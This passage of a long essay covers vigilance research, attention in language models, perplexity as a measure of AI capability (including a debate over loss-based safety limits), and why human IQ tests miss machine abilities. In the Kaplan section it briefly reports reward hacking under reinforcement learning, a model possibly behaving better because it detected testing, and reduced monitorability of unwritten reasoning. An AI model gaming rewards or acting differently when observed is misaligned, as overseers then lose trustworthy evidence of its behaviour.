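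Newer studies vary how obvious the signal is, which lets researchers detect another kind of failure, called a lapse. A cautious observer misses mainly faint signals, and one who has lost sensitivity confuses faint signals with non-signals more often. During a lapse, the observer isn't paying attention and misses even the most obvious signals. McCarley and Yamani used this method to test 99 young adults in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (2021), and found evidence that they became more cautious, less sensitive and more prone to lapses.

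In *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* (2026), McCarley, Gyles and colleagues asked 356 people to judge the distance between two small marks 40 times a minute against a flickering background. The researchers chose these conditions to make a loss of sensitivity likely. Participants became more cautious and lapsed more often, but the study found decisive evidence against any loss of sensitivity. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier study that had seemed to show such a loss, and concluded that the apparent loss came from using the wrong statistical model. In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (2026), Skinner, Cook and colleagues report the same pattern for another task.

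The dispute continues. Klein and Feltmate accept that some measured losses are artefacts, but they don't think this justifies rejecting the losses for every kind of watch. They want researchers to repeat Parasuraman's comparison of tasks with better methods. Still, the newest evidence favours caution and lapses as the explanations. If it holds up, people can still recognise a signal after a long watch, but they miss some because they want more evidence before reporting one or are thinking about something else.

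Some of the extra caution may be sensible. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 studies suggesting that people overestimate how common signals are at first, then report fewer as they learn the true rate.

### Why it gets worse

According to resource-depletion theory, watching uses up a limited supply of mental resources that only rest can restore. The theory fits the fact that people find such tasks tiring and stressful, and that harder tasks often produce steeper declines. But Sharpe and Tyndall (2025) point out in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that the theory does not explain why the decline begins so soon, or why a short break or a change of task restores attention so quickly.

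The effect of feedback is also hard for this theory to explain, because telling people how well they have done doesn't give them rest. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) had students watch for a zero among normal and backward Ds. A new character appeared about once a second, for 40 milliseconds. After every 90 characters, the students had a ten-second pause, during which some saw their accuracy and others saw only a countdown.

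In the first experiment, 595 students watched for nine minutes. Sensitivity fell clearly without feedback and hardly at all with it. Part of the difference came from an improvement right after the first score. In the second, 99 students watched for 18 minutes, and feedback cut the decline by more than half. In the third, with 281 students at a more selective university, feedback made no difference.

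Robison and colleagues then found that feedback had helped students with low scores on reasoning tests most, and those with the highest scores hardly at all. This might explain the third result, but they had not planned the analysis, and the experiments took place in different settings. They also replaced false-alarm rates of zero with 1%, which could have produced some of the apparent loss of sensitivity. A defender of depletion could say that feedback makes people use more of their remaining resources. Even so, a simple version of the theory does not predict that showing people their scores will keep their performance steady.

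According to mindlessness theory, monotony leads people to respond automatically, and their attention drifts. Sharpe and Tyndall object that performance also declines in complex, engaging tasks that people can't do automatically. Hemmerich and colleagues discuss the idea that too much and too little mental work are both harmful. One study found the smallest decline at an intermediate level of mental work, but other studies have not always replicated the result.

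According to resource-control theory, the supply of resources stays the same, but people gradually lose control over where it goes. The mind wanders by default, so keeping it on a task takes control, and as control weakens, more of the supply goes to other thoughts. Hemmerich and colleagues find the theory's explanation of why control weakens rather abstract, and they cite a study in which control did not weaken.

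*Examining the Role of Task Requirements* (Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues, 2018) describes a different version in which control itself runs out. That version would also have to explain quick recovery. The paper's experiment weakens one argument for the older depletion theory, that tasks involving memory show steeper declines because they drain an additional supply. Students watched pairs of letters for 40 minutes, and the task that relied on memory showed a steeper decline only when the researchers counted slow answers as mistakes.

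The opportunity-cost account treats the decline as a kind of unconscious choice. The mind keeps comparing the value of the task with the value of doing or thinking about something else, and a dull task gradually comes to seem less valuable than the alternatives. This explains why rewards often help. The account has more trouble explaining why the lifeguards whom Sharpe and Tyndall describe became worse at spotting drowning swimmers within ten minutes, whatever their experience, since it is hard to see how other thoughts could be worth more than a swimmer's life. Supporters can reply that drownings are so rare that the expected value of watching at any one moment is low, but the theory is difficult to test if they can choose the values after seeing the results.

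Rann and Almor (2025) derive a clearer prediction in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*. If people shift their attention to where it is most useful, performance on one of two simultaneous tasks should improve as performance on the other declines. They had 123 people follow a target in a driving simulator while responding to signals, and concluded that the results supported a mixture of theories. Most reviewers now reach a similar conclusion. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), introducing a collection of new studies in *Advances in vigilance research*, write that no single theory so far explains why performance declines over time.

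### Whether people can keep watch

Sharpe and Tyndall argue that perfect vigilance, which they define as absolute and uninterrupted awareness of one's surroundings, is impossible for people. Attention seems to rise and fall several times a second. The brain networks that support it fluctuate, and people could not do without the network involved in mind-wandering, because it also has useful functions such as storing memories. Short lapses into sleep become more common as a task goes on. People also have to remind themselves of their goal from time to time, which briefly takes their attention off the task. Lifeguards, security camera operators and nuclear plant staff all have lapses, however skilled or motivated they are.

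The conclusion is plausible, but very little work requires perfection, and people can do a task usefully without doing it perfectly. Surgeons, for instance, perform operations that last for hours. A gap of a tenth of a second does not matter to a lifeguard, because drowning takes much longer. A smoke detector also samples the air at intervals, which does no harm because fires last longer than the gaps. Longer lapses do matter, sometimes terribly, but someone who has a few in an afternoon has still worked all afternoon.

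Sharpe and Tyndall discuss several apparent exceptions. With intensive training, US Army Rangers and other elite soldiers can stay vigilant beyond the usual limits. Experienced Buddhist monks can hold their attention steady through long meditation sessions. Modafinil, a stimulant drug, reduces the decline in vigilance even in people who have slept well. Sharpe and Tyndall argue that elite performers' attention still fluctuates when researchers look closely, and that training and drugs help people manage their limits without removing them.

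This defends the claim about perfection but makes it almost impossible to challenge, since any performance short of perfect would confirm it. The soldiers and monks are evidence that training can extend how long people can work usefully. Modafinil is less relevant, since someone who takes it is arguably no longer unaided.

Laboratory tasks may also exaggerate the problem. Hemmerich and colleagues discuss Peter Hancock's view that the decline occurs largely because experimenters force people to watch something dull. They mention a study in which people checked breast scans for signs of cancer and their sensitivity did not fall over time. But drivers of automated cars do become worse at noticing critical events, and so do people who monitor surveillance and military equipment.

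The limit becomes much firmer over days, because people have to sleep. Klein and Feltmate describe dolphins that went on detecting tones for 120 hours, probably because they can sleep with one half of the brain at a time. No amount of training would let a person do the same. A smoke detector's advantage over people is therefore only a matter of degree over an afternoon, but it becomes a difference in kind over a week.

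Not all animals are like dolphins. Rats and jumping spiders get worse with time much as people do, and caffeine helps both of them.

### Concentration as a sign of intelligence

People often treat the ability to concentrate as a sign of intelligence, and some lists of the abilities an AGI should have include attention. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James argued that the long concentration geniuses are known for is a result of their genius rather than its cause, because a rich mind keeps finding new things in its subject. He thought willpower alone holds attention for only a few seconds at a time, after which a person has to bring it back. If James was right, a genius might have no great advantage at Mackworth's clock, where there is nothing new to find.

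The experiments by Robison and colleagues allow a rough check, because many of their students also took three reasoning tests: completing patterns, continuing number series, and finding the odd one out among sets of letters. Students with higher scores were somewhat better at telling zeros from Ds. The correlation was .25 in the first experiment and .19 in the third, so reasoning scores accounted for about 6% and 4% of the variation in this ability. Students who said beforehand that they were motivated also did better, with correlations between .24 and .43. Good performance was therefore at least as much a sign of motivation as of reasoning ability.

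The task lasted at most 18 minutes and used hard-to-see characters, so it shows little about who could keep watch for a whole day. A week-long test would show nothing about differences between people, because everyone would fall asleep.

### What a detector does

In signal detection theory, a smoke detector has a sensitivity and a threshold, as a person does. A lower threshold would detect smaller fires but also cause more false alarms from burnt toast. The detector therefore makes mistakes too, but an hour of monitoring does not raise its threshold or distract it. Dust and a dying battery can change its performance, though usually over months or years.

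The detector manages this partly because somebody has already decided what it should look for. Its job is much smaller than that of a person on night watch, who may also notice a strange noise, a leaking pipe or an open window. Sharpe and Tyndall report that in factories, automated inspection systems find known kinds of defect more consistently than people over long periods, while people are better at noticing unexpected defects.

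### Language models and long tasks

Language models contain an operation called attention, which has little in common with the human kind. To predict the next word, a model gives each earlier word a score for how relevant it is, turns the scores into weights, and uses them to take a weighted average of the information it has calculated for those words. If word i has the score sᵢ, its weight is

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ),

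where the sum in the denominator runs over all the words. The weights therefore add up to 1. The model does this many times over, with different scores each time. None of it is tiring. The model's internal settings normally stay fixed while people use it, so the same text leads to essentially the same probabilities whether the model has been running for a minute or a year.

A long text can still dilute a model's attention. Suppose only one word matters, and its score gives it 1,000 times the weight of any other. It receives half of the total weight among 1,000 other words, but only about 1% among 100,000. Models can learn to favor the relevant word more strongly than this, so length does not have to hurt them.

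In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave language models a question and a pile of documents, one of which contained the answer. The models usually did best when that document was at the beginning or end of the pile, and worse when it was in the middle. With the answer in the middle of a long pile, one model did worse than with no documents. Those models are long out of date, but the pattern is quite unlike Mackworth's, because accuracy varied with the answer's position in piles of the same length.

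Long tasks are a different test because they require a model to take many steps in a row. The research organisation METR measures the length of a software task by how long it takes a skilled person. In March 2025, it estimated that the best model it had tested could complete about half of the tasks that take people around 50 minutes, and that the length of task the best models could complete half the time had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. Later models have well exceeded 50 minutes on this measure.

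A system can fail more often at longer tasks without getting worse as it goes along, because longer tasks give it more chances to fail. If an agent has a constant 99% chance of getting each step right, and a single mistake ruins the task, it will complete only 37% of tasks with 100 steps. With a 99.9% chance, it will complete 90% of them.

To find something like a vigilance decrement, researchers have to check whether mistakes become more common at later steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave models a long series of simple additions, along with the plan and all the numbers they needed, and accuracy at each step still fell as the series went on. This was partly because the models made more mistakes when the text they were working from contained their earlier mistakes. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this effect.

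The remedies also differ. Mackworth's observers recovered after half an hour away from the clock. A language model doesn't benefit from such a break, but it can recover at once if someone removes the mistakes from its text.

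## Predicting text, and its use as a measure of machine intelligence

People are worse than language models at predicting text, yet some researchers treat this ability as central to machine intelligence. By contrast, hardly anyone takes producing random digits or keeping watch as a sign of intelligence in a machine. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from the single, much simpler process of training a predictor on a very large amount of data. Pachocki is chief scientist at OpenAI and wants AI developers to set shared safety limits based partly on how well their models predict.

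### Scoring a prediction

Language models predict tokens, which are words or parts of words. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, researchers score a model by looking up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. They take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results. This average is the loss, and perplexity is its exponential:

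loss = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ  and  perplexity = exp(loss).

Suppose a text begins "Every night" and continues "the cat slept", and a model gave these three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

| Token | Probability | −ln p | −log₂ p (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1/2 | 0.69 | 1 |
| cat | 1/4 | 1.39 | 2 |
| slept | 1/8 | 2.08 | 3 |
| Average | | 1.39 | 2 |

The loss is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, so the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

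One badly predicted word can greatly raise a model's perplexity. If the model had given "slept" a probability of only 1/1,000, its perplexity would have been 20. If it had given the word a probability of zero, its perplexity would have been infinite, however well it predicted everything else.

Researchers use text that the model did not see in training, because it could have memorised anything it did see. The measurement is called "pretraining loss" because they usually take it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns only to predict text.

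### Why better prediction means better compression

Anyone with a good predictor can use it to shrink a file. One method divides the range from 0 to 1 among the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities. In the example, "the" gets half of the range, "cat" gets a quarter of that half, and "slept" gets an eighth of that piece, which is 1/64 of the whole. Six binary digits can pick out one of 64 equal pieces, so the sender needs to send only about six bits. A receiver with the same model divides the range in the same way and reads off the words. Without a model, each token from a vocabulary of 65,536 would take 16 bits, or 48 bits for all three.

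A token to which the model assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode, which is the loss on a different scale. A model with a lower loss therefore produces shorter files. This saves space only if the receiver already has the model, which may be much larger than the text. Marcus Hutter, who helped define intelligence as success across many environments, has offered a prize since 2006 for compressing a sample of Wikipedia. Under the prize's rules, the size of the decompression program counts toward the total.

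Hutter set up the prize because he thinks compressing text well takes intelligence. The argument is that a predictor that has learned spelling and grammar will still make errors where a text depends on how the world works. After "317 × 913 =", the next tokens should be 289,421, and a model that has never seen this calculation can give them a high probability only by doing the multiplication. Predicting the murderer's name in the last chapter of a detective story may require following the clues. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* claims that a model that compresses better also generalises better, so small improvements in loss can have large effects on what it can do.

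Some evidence suggests that predictors learn more than the habits of the text they trained on. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Grégoire Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a model trained mainly on text, to compress other kinds of data. It reduced pieces of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%. PNG, a format designed for images, reduced the photographs to 58.5%, and FLAC, designed for sound, reduced the speech to 30.3%. Chinchilla's figures exclude the size of the model itself. Compressing data well doesn't necessarily show understanding, since PNG also finds patterns in pictures and nobody thinks it understands them.

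A bigger difficulty is that loss is an average over every token. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a calculation, and a model raises its probability for that token from 1% to 99%. That is a large gain in arithmetic, but it lowers the loss by less than 0.0005. The model could get about the same reduction by raising its probability for each of 1,000 commas in the same 10,000 tokens from 60% to 60.3%. A model with the lowest possible loss would have to predict both the answers and the commas well, but a moderate improvement could come from either, and the loss alone is not enough to tell which.

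### People against the models

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, tested human prediction in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). A person guessed an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, with spaces counted as letters, and kept guessing each letter until it was right. In one passage of 102 letters, the first guess was right 79 times, and only eight letters took more than five guesses. Shannon pointed out that the list of guess counts was another form of the text, because an identical twin of the guesser, who always made the same guesses, could use it to recover the original.

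Shannon estimated from lists like this that each new letter carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information for a reader who knows the previous hundred. It would carry 4.75 bits if all 27 symbols were equally likely. In 1978, Thomas Cover and Roger King had people bet on the next letter, inferred the probabilities people assigned from the size of their bets, and arrived at about 1.3 bits.

People are evidently good at predicting letters, though many letters are easy to guess once a word has begun. Shannon had no language model to compare people with. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues compared people with language models in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), using tokens from web pages.

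In their first experiment, 60 people guessed the next token in a text, seeing the right answer after each guess. They made more than 18,000 guesses and got about 29% right. The largest GPT-3 model, then two years old, got about half right. People also did worse than much smaller models, including Ada, the weakest version of GPT-3 that OpenAI sold.

The second experiment measured perplexity. This is harder because nobody can write down a probability for every token in a vocabulary of about 50,000, so the researchers showed people two tokens, the real one and one that a small language model had suggested, and asked how likely each was to be the real one. This works because a person's probabilities must add up to 1. If someone finds "slept" twice as likely as "ate", four times as likely as "sat", and so on through the vocabulary, these ratios determine the probability of "slept". A sample of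 these comparisons is enough to estimate it. People again did worse than Ada.

### Ability, practice or a way to answer

The second experiment probably made people look worse at predicting text than they are. They had to express their confidence as a number, which few people practise, and doing this badly worsens their perplexity score. This can't fully explain why they lost, because they also lost the first experiment, which asked only for a best guess.

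Lack of practice may explain more. A language model in training makes billions of predictions and gets a correction after each one, whereas the participants had at most a few hours of practice. They also had to guess tokens, which sometimes split words in places no reader would expect. A few hours of feedback made Neuringer's students far better at pressing keys randomly, and fifteen minutes of instruction raised ophthalmologists above chance on retinal photographs. The 2022 results therefore do not show how well a trained person could predict text.

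But training in prediction would not supply all the knowledge that prediction needs. The next word of a web page may depend on the rules of a tax, the plot of a television series or the name of a function in a programming language. Yampolskiy suggests proving that a task is impossible for people by comparing the material to be learned with what a person could take in over 120 years. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about five billion words in that time. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, or well over 200 billion words, so no person could learn what it learned by reading the same text. The proof is incomplete, because people may learn more from each word and might predict as well after reading much less.

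Language models' advantage over people at guessing the next word seems to be one of degree. They are superhuman in kind at the full task, which is to give a probability for every token that could come next. At one number a second, a person would need about 14 hours to do this for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and would then have predicted a single token. The models' advantage here has more to do with speed than with insight into language.

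### A proposal to limit AI by its perplexity

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models since 2022, a figure companies normally keep secret. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that OpenAI measured it on its internal source code, and lists the abilities that Pachocki associates with each level. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, could hold a fluent conversation at a loss of about 0.99. GPT-4 reached about 0.91, and models began to produce new mathematics near 0.76. The drop from 0.99 to 0.76 is equivalent to a drop in perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1. An unreleased model has since reached a loss of 0.732.

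Pachocki wants AI companies to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a certain milestone. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives the main reasons for choosing loss. Loss sums up a broad range of abilities in one number and can still show improvement after models reach top scores on ordinary tests. It can also give warning of abilities that nobody has tested for yet, and developers can measure it before the later stages of training, which may carry their own risks. OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have since called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with perplexity as a possible measure.

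The published figures support the proposal only in part. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to them. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. But 机器之心 reports that improvement in the models' scores on a broad index of capabilities did not speed up nearly as much. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss had hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the models became much more capable.

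Some of this could be a fault in the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sudden bend in the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of text. thezvi doubts that this explains the bend, but adds that models that divide text into tokens differently get different scores, which makes it hard to compare companies. It is also hard to know what a given loss means. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. Pachocki could match losses to abilities only after the models existed, but a safety limit has to be set beforehand.

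### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its own losses along with a reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be, but sees three problems with using it as a limit.

One problem is that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers and completed tasks. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests.

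| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the two companies' losses are not comparable, because each uses its own data and units. Within each company, models with almost the same loss differ widely in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes most of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. A loss limit set between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss indicates the rough minimum of its current capability, but not how capable it could become.

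Kaplan's second objection is that companies could make their models' losses look worse without harming their products. They could change how the last part of pretraining works, train partly on a different objective, or test the model on text in an unfamiliar format. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this would cost the company almost nothing. By contrast, a company that wanted a low score on a capability index would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

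Third, a cap on pretraining would push companies towards smaller pretrained models with more reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks that would be more dangerous, since a badly designed reward can train a model to maximise its score by any means. As evidence, 机器之心 cites automated checks for misaligned behaviour in four recent Claude models. The smallest scored 3.19 and the largest 2.67, where lower is better. Kaplan accepts that this evidence is preliminary, partly because the largest model was the most likely to detect that it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason.

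OpenAI has a reason to worry about strong pretraining too, because models with a lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for people to check. Kaplan concedes this but expects the models that do the monitoring to improve as well. The two sides disagree about which stage of training is riskier, and evidence from four models at one company is not enough to settle that. Kaplan's table is hard to dispute on the narrower question of whether loss measures what a finished model can do, especially since half the losses in it are OpenAI's own.

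### How much a fixed perplexity leaves open

The comparison between GPT-4o and o3 shows that capability can rise while loss stands still, but a few pairs of models don't show how fast. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the rate from 19 models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the perplexity of the pretrained version of each and fitted a formula that predicts the finished model's score on the capability index:

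score = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date.

The last term measures how much models with the same perplexity improved over time, which was 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed perplexity was 52% as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text. This weakens one complaint about OpenAI's figures, that recent models simply train on more code.

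If the same rate applied to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov thinks this could still be worthwhile but is unsure that the estimate would hold under a real cap. Companies would then have more reason to invest in everything else, and progress at a fixed perplexity might speed up.

### A sign of intelligence in some machines

Ivanov's formula also supports Pachocki's view. Perplexity and release date together explained 90% of the variation in scores among models ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Among language models of the same period, those that predict text better will usually do better at other things too.

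The relationship does not hold when people are included. In 2022, the language model Ada predicted tokens better than the people who took part in Shlegeris and colleagues' experiments, but it often failed at simple questions that nearly all of them could have answered. Predicting text is therefore not the same as being intelligent, or Ada would have been more intelligent than they were. People acquire most of their abilities in other ways and have never needed to assign probabilities to tokens, so their scores on this task are a poor guide to what else they can do.

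Language models acquire much of their knowledge by learning to predict text, so their prediction scores help indicate what else they can do. Reinforcement learning then adds abilities that these scores don't measure, so the scores become less informative as more of a model's training comes from that stage. A smoke detector's constant monitoring doesn't indicate other abilities in this way, because nothing else the detector can do depends on it.

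## How tests made for people leave out what no person can do

Text prediction is a useful measure of language models partly because models differ in how well they predict text. Intelligence tests likewise rely on differences between people. A question is useful if some people get it right and others don't, and if their answers correlate with something else worth knowing about them. Test makers therefore drop a task that everybody fails, without having to decide whether it takes intelligence.

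### Items that everyone fails

The psychologist Arthur Jensen, a prominent defender of the *g* factor, explains the statistics with hurdles. Jensen (1994), in *Phlogiston, Animal Magnetism, and Intelligence*, supposes that 60% of adults can reliably jump a two-foot hurdle and 40% cannot. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the variance, a measure of how much people's scores differ, is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. In general, an item that a share *p* of people pass has a variance of

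p(1 − p).

When a test item is scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the variance in people's scores is largest, at 0.25, when half of them pass. It falls to 0.09 when one person in ten passes and to about 0.001 when one in a thousand does. Nobody can jump a ten-foot hurdle, so scores on that item would have zero variance.

If everyone fails a test item, its scores have no variance and its correlation with any other item is undefined. The correlation between two items is their covariance, which measures how far they rise and fall together, divided by the product of their standard deviations. For an item that everyone fails, this is zero divided by zero. Factor analysis, the method that extracts *g*, starts from a table of correlations, so it cannot place such an item. If a test asked people to recite a million digits without any detectable pattern, the analysis could not show whether the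 task had much or little to do with *g*.

Multiple-choice items are a little different, because people can get them right by luck. Before their lesson, the ophthalmologists in Vancouver picked the man's eye about half the time, so the answers to each pair of images had nearly the largest possible variance. But they were guessing, and guesses correlate with other answers only by chance, so a test-maker would have dropped these items too. After fifteen minutes of instruction, some of the answers reflected what the ophthalmologists could see, and the same items might have become usable. A test can therefore leave out a task that people could learn, because nobody has taught it yet.

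Many modern tests use item response theory, which gives each item a difficulty *b* and each person an ability θ on the same scale. In a common version, the chance of passing is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where *a* measures how sharply the item separates stronger from weaker test-takers. The information from an item, meaning how much an answer narrows down the estimate of a person's ability, is a²P(1 − P). With *a* set to 1, it falls quickly as items become too hard.

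| Difficulty minus ability | Chance of passing | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.105 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.018 |
| 8 | 0.03% | 0.0003 |

We would need about 750 items from the bottom row to learn as much about an average person as we learn from one item in the top row. A test that long would have no takers, and nobody would have a reason to write it.

The formula itself does not favour people. For a machine eight units above the average person, the hardest item in the table would give 0.25, and the item matched to the average person would give 0.0003. The problem is measuring how hard the items are. Test-makers estimate *b* from how many people of known ability pass an item, and if nobody passes, the best-fitting estimate is infinity. The best-fitting ability estimate for a machine that passes every item is also infinity.

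These statistics exclude levels of performance, but not necessarily whole abilities. Jensen's best example comes from tasks that are too easy, such as pressing a button when a light comes on. Healthy adults almost never get these wrong, so they have no variance as pass-or-fail items. But Jensen reports that when researchers time responses in milliseconds, tasks involving a choice or a comparison correlate with *g* at about −.35 each, and at about −.70 when several are combined. (The correlations are negative because people with higher *g* tend to have shorter times.) Similarly, some psychologists score people on how random their digits are or how many signals they miss in ten minutes. But researchers can't learn from a human sample what a score far beyond everyone's would mean.

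### Scores that compare people with people

An IQ describes a person's position among other people. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes the original method, which divided mental age by actual age and multiplied by 100. A 12-year-old who performed like a typical 14-year-old had an IQ of 117. An ability that nobody has at any age could not affect the result.

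Makers of IQ tests today usually give the test to a large sample of the population, then set the average score to 100 and the standard deviation to 15. Someone with an IQ of 115 has done better than about 84% of people, and someone with an IQ of 130 has done better than about 98%. Adding ten items that everyone failed would not change anyone's IQ. If a machine passed every item, including those ten, the scale could place it only somewhere above the best person in the sample. In a sample of 2,000, that person would have an IQ of about 150.

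Test-makers also check whether scores predict something outside the test, such as school grades or performance at work. According to Jensen, *g* accounts for most of this predictive power, and tests without it would be nearly useless for choosing students or employees. An item that all applicants fail cannot help an employer choose between them. The outcomes also depend on what people can do. Schools teach what pupils can learn, and companies use machines for tasks people can't do, such as generating random numbers or monitoring something constantly.

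Chollet concludes that a "valid" measure of intelligence makes sense only in relation to what humans value, and calls it pointless to include tasks humans cannot perform. This is hard to dispute when the aim is to compare people with each other.

### What *g* can and cannot show

Jensen defines an ability as anything a person can do with some consistency, which leaves out abilities that only machines have. He also excludes the effects of fatigue, which may be part of what Mackworth measured with his clock. He says that factors such as *g* summarise how people differ and do not by themselves show how the mind or brain works.

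This method misses abilities that everyone has, as well as those that everyone lacks. Almost every adult can follow a spoken instruction, recognise a cup from an unfamiliar angle and remember what they were doing a minute ago. Pass-or-fail items testing these abilities would have almost no variance, yet a machine that could do none of them would not seem very intelligent. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) point out in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* that ordinary IQ tests leave out important elements of intelligence because nearly all people have them. Some of these elements appear in tests for young children, people with intellectual disabilities and animals.

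Understanding a simple instruction has something to do with intelligence, even though it is absent from *g*. The absence of machine-level random generation and week-long vigilance from *g* is therefore no evidence about whether they are part of intelligence, and anyone who wants to exclude them needs another argument.

Chollet compares intelligence with physical fitness. If researchers tested many people at running, swimming, sit-ups and throwing a basketball, the results would probably all correlate, and a general factor of fitness would emerge. Even the fittest person could not cope on the surface of Venus, but fitness tests don't need to cover this because everyone would fail equally. Chollet thinks human thought is specialised in the same way. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than a very simple rule,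 roughly that of always going to the farthest remaining point. A test with only short-route problems would make people seem good at planning routes in general.

A defender of *g* could reply that it reflects something real in the brain, which machines might also have. Jensen thinks mental processing speed is a large part of it. He also reports that people with higher *g* have steadier reaction times, and that steadiness usually predicts *g* better than speed does. But an electric doorbell responds to its button faster than any person could, and in practically the same time at every press. If these correlations held outside the human population, the doorbell would be extremely intelligent. As with random digits, performance on one task indicates other abilities only when the performers are as alike as people are.

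Jensen wanted psychologists to study *g* and the other factors and to give up the word "intelligence", as chemists gave up phlogiston, a substance once thought to escape from burning things. He did not offer *g* as a definition of intelligence.

### A short program with an ordinary IQ

Tests made for people can also overrate a machine. Sanghi and Dowe's program had about 960 lines of code and began as an undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester. It identified the type of question from keywords such as "number" and "sequence", then tried a fixed set of rules. Given 7, 10, 13, 16, it could find that the numbers rise by three. It could also continue 0, 1, 3, 6, 11, 19 with 32. The steps in that sequence are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and from the third onward each is the sum of the previous two. For word puzzles, such as finding two letters that complete "ma", "fa" and "chara", it searched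 a list of 25,143 words.

On twelve IQ tests, the program scored between 59 and 112.5, with an average of 96. Sanghi and Dowe helped it by rewriting most of the questions in a form it could read. For types of question it could not attempt, including all those with pictures, they added the score that guessing would earn on average. Nine of the twelve scores were 95 or higher, yet nobody would say that the program had nearly average intelligence.

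The program did well on tests with a lot of mathematics and pattern-finding, and badly on tests of language and general knowledge. Sanghi and Dowe remark that it would be rather abnormal to score over 120 on one IQ test and under 50 on another, and the program came fairly close to that. People who are good at number series tend to be good at many other things, so a few series can indicate abilities there is no time to test. That inference fails for the program, which could do little besides the series.

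Chollet says that in such cases the developers solve the problems, and the program only stores their solutions. A program called ANALOGY did the same with geometric puzzles in the 1960s. Training a system on very many similar puzzles can have much the same effect. Test-makers assume that people have not practised the questions, but they cannot assume this about a machine.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo wrote their paper to answer the psychologist Douglas Detterman, who in 2011 had challenged AI researchers to give their systems IQ tests. They agree that IQ tests are better than single tasks such as chess. But if test-makers responded to the small program by choosing questions it could not answer, they would soon have to replace those questions as programs improved. The result would resemble a CAPTCHA, the distorted text that websites used to keep out automated visitors. A CAPTCHA separates people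 from current machines, but reading distorted text is a poor measure of intelligence.

They also argue that there is no population of machines to serve as a standard. A programmer can make a machine that fails the easy items and passes the hard ones, so human pass rates do not show how hard an item is for machines. An item's link to *g* in people does not carry over to machines either. Completing a series is among the best indicators of *g* in people, but a program needed only a few simple rules to do it. Reading distorted text probably has very little to do with *g*, yet most machines at the time could not do it.

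The point about populations has weakened since 2012, because language models have similar designs and training, and their scores on many tests rise together. One could treat them as a population and choose test items for them as psychologists do for people. Predicting text would be an excellent item, but naming random digits might be a poor one, since a very small model did better at producing random output than some of the most capable models. The results would still apply only to language models, just as *g* applies only to people.

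### The imitation game

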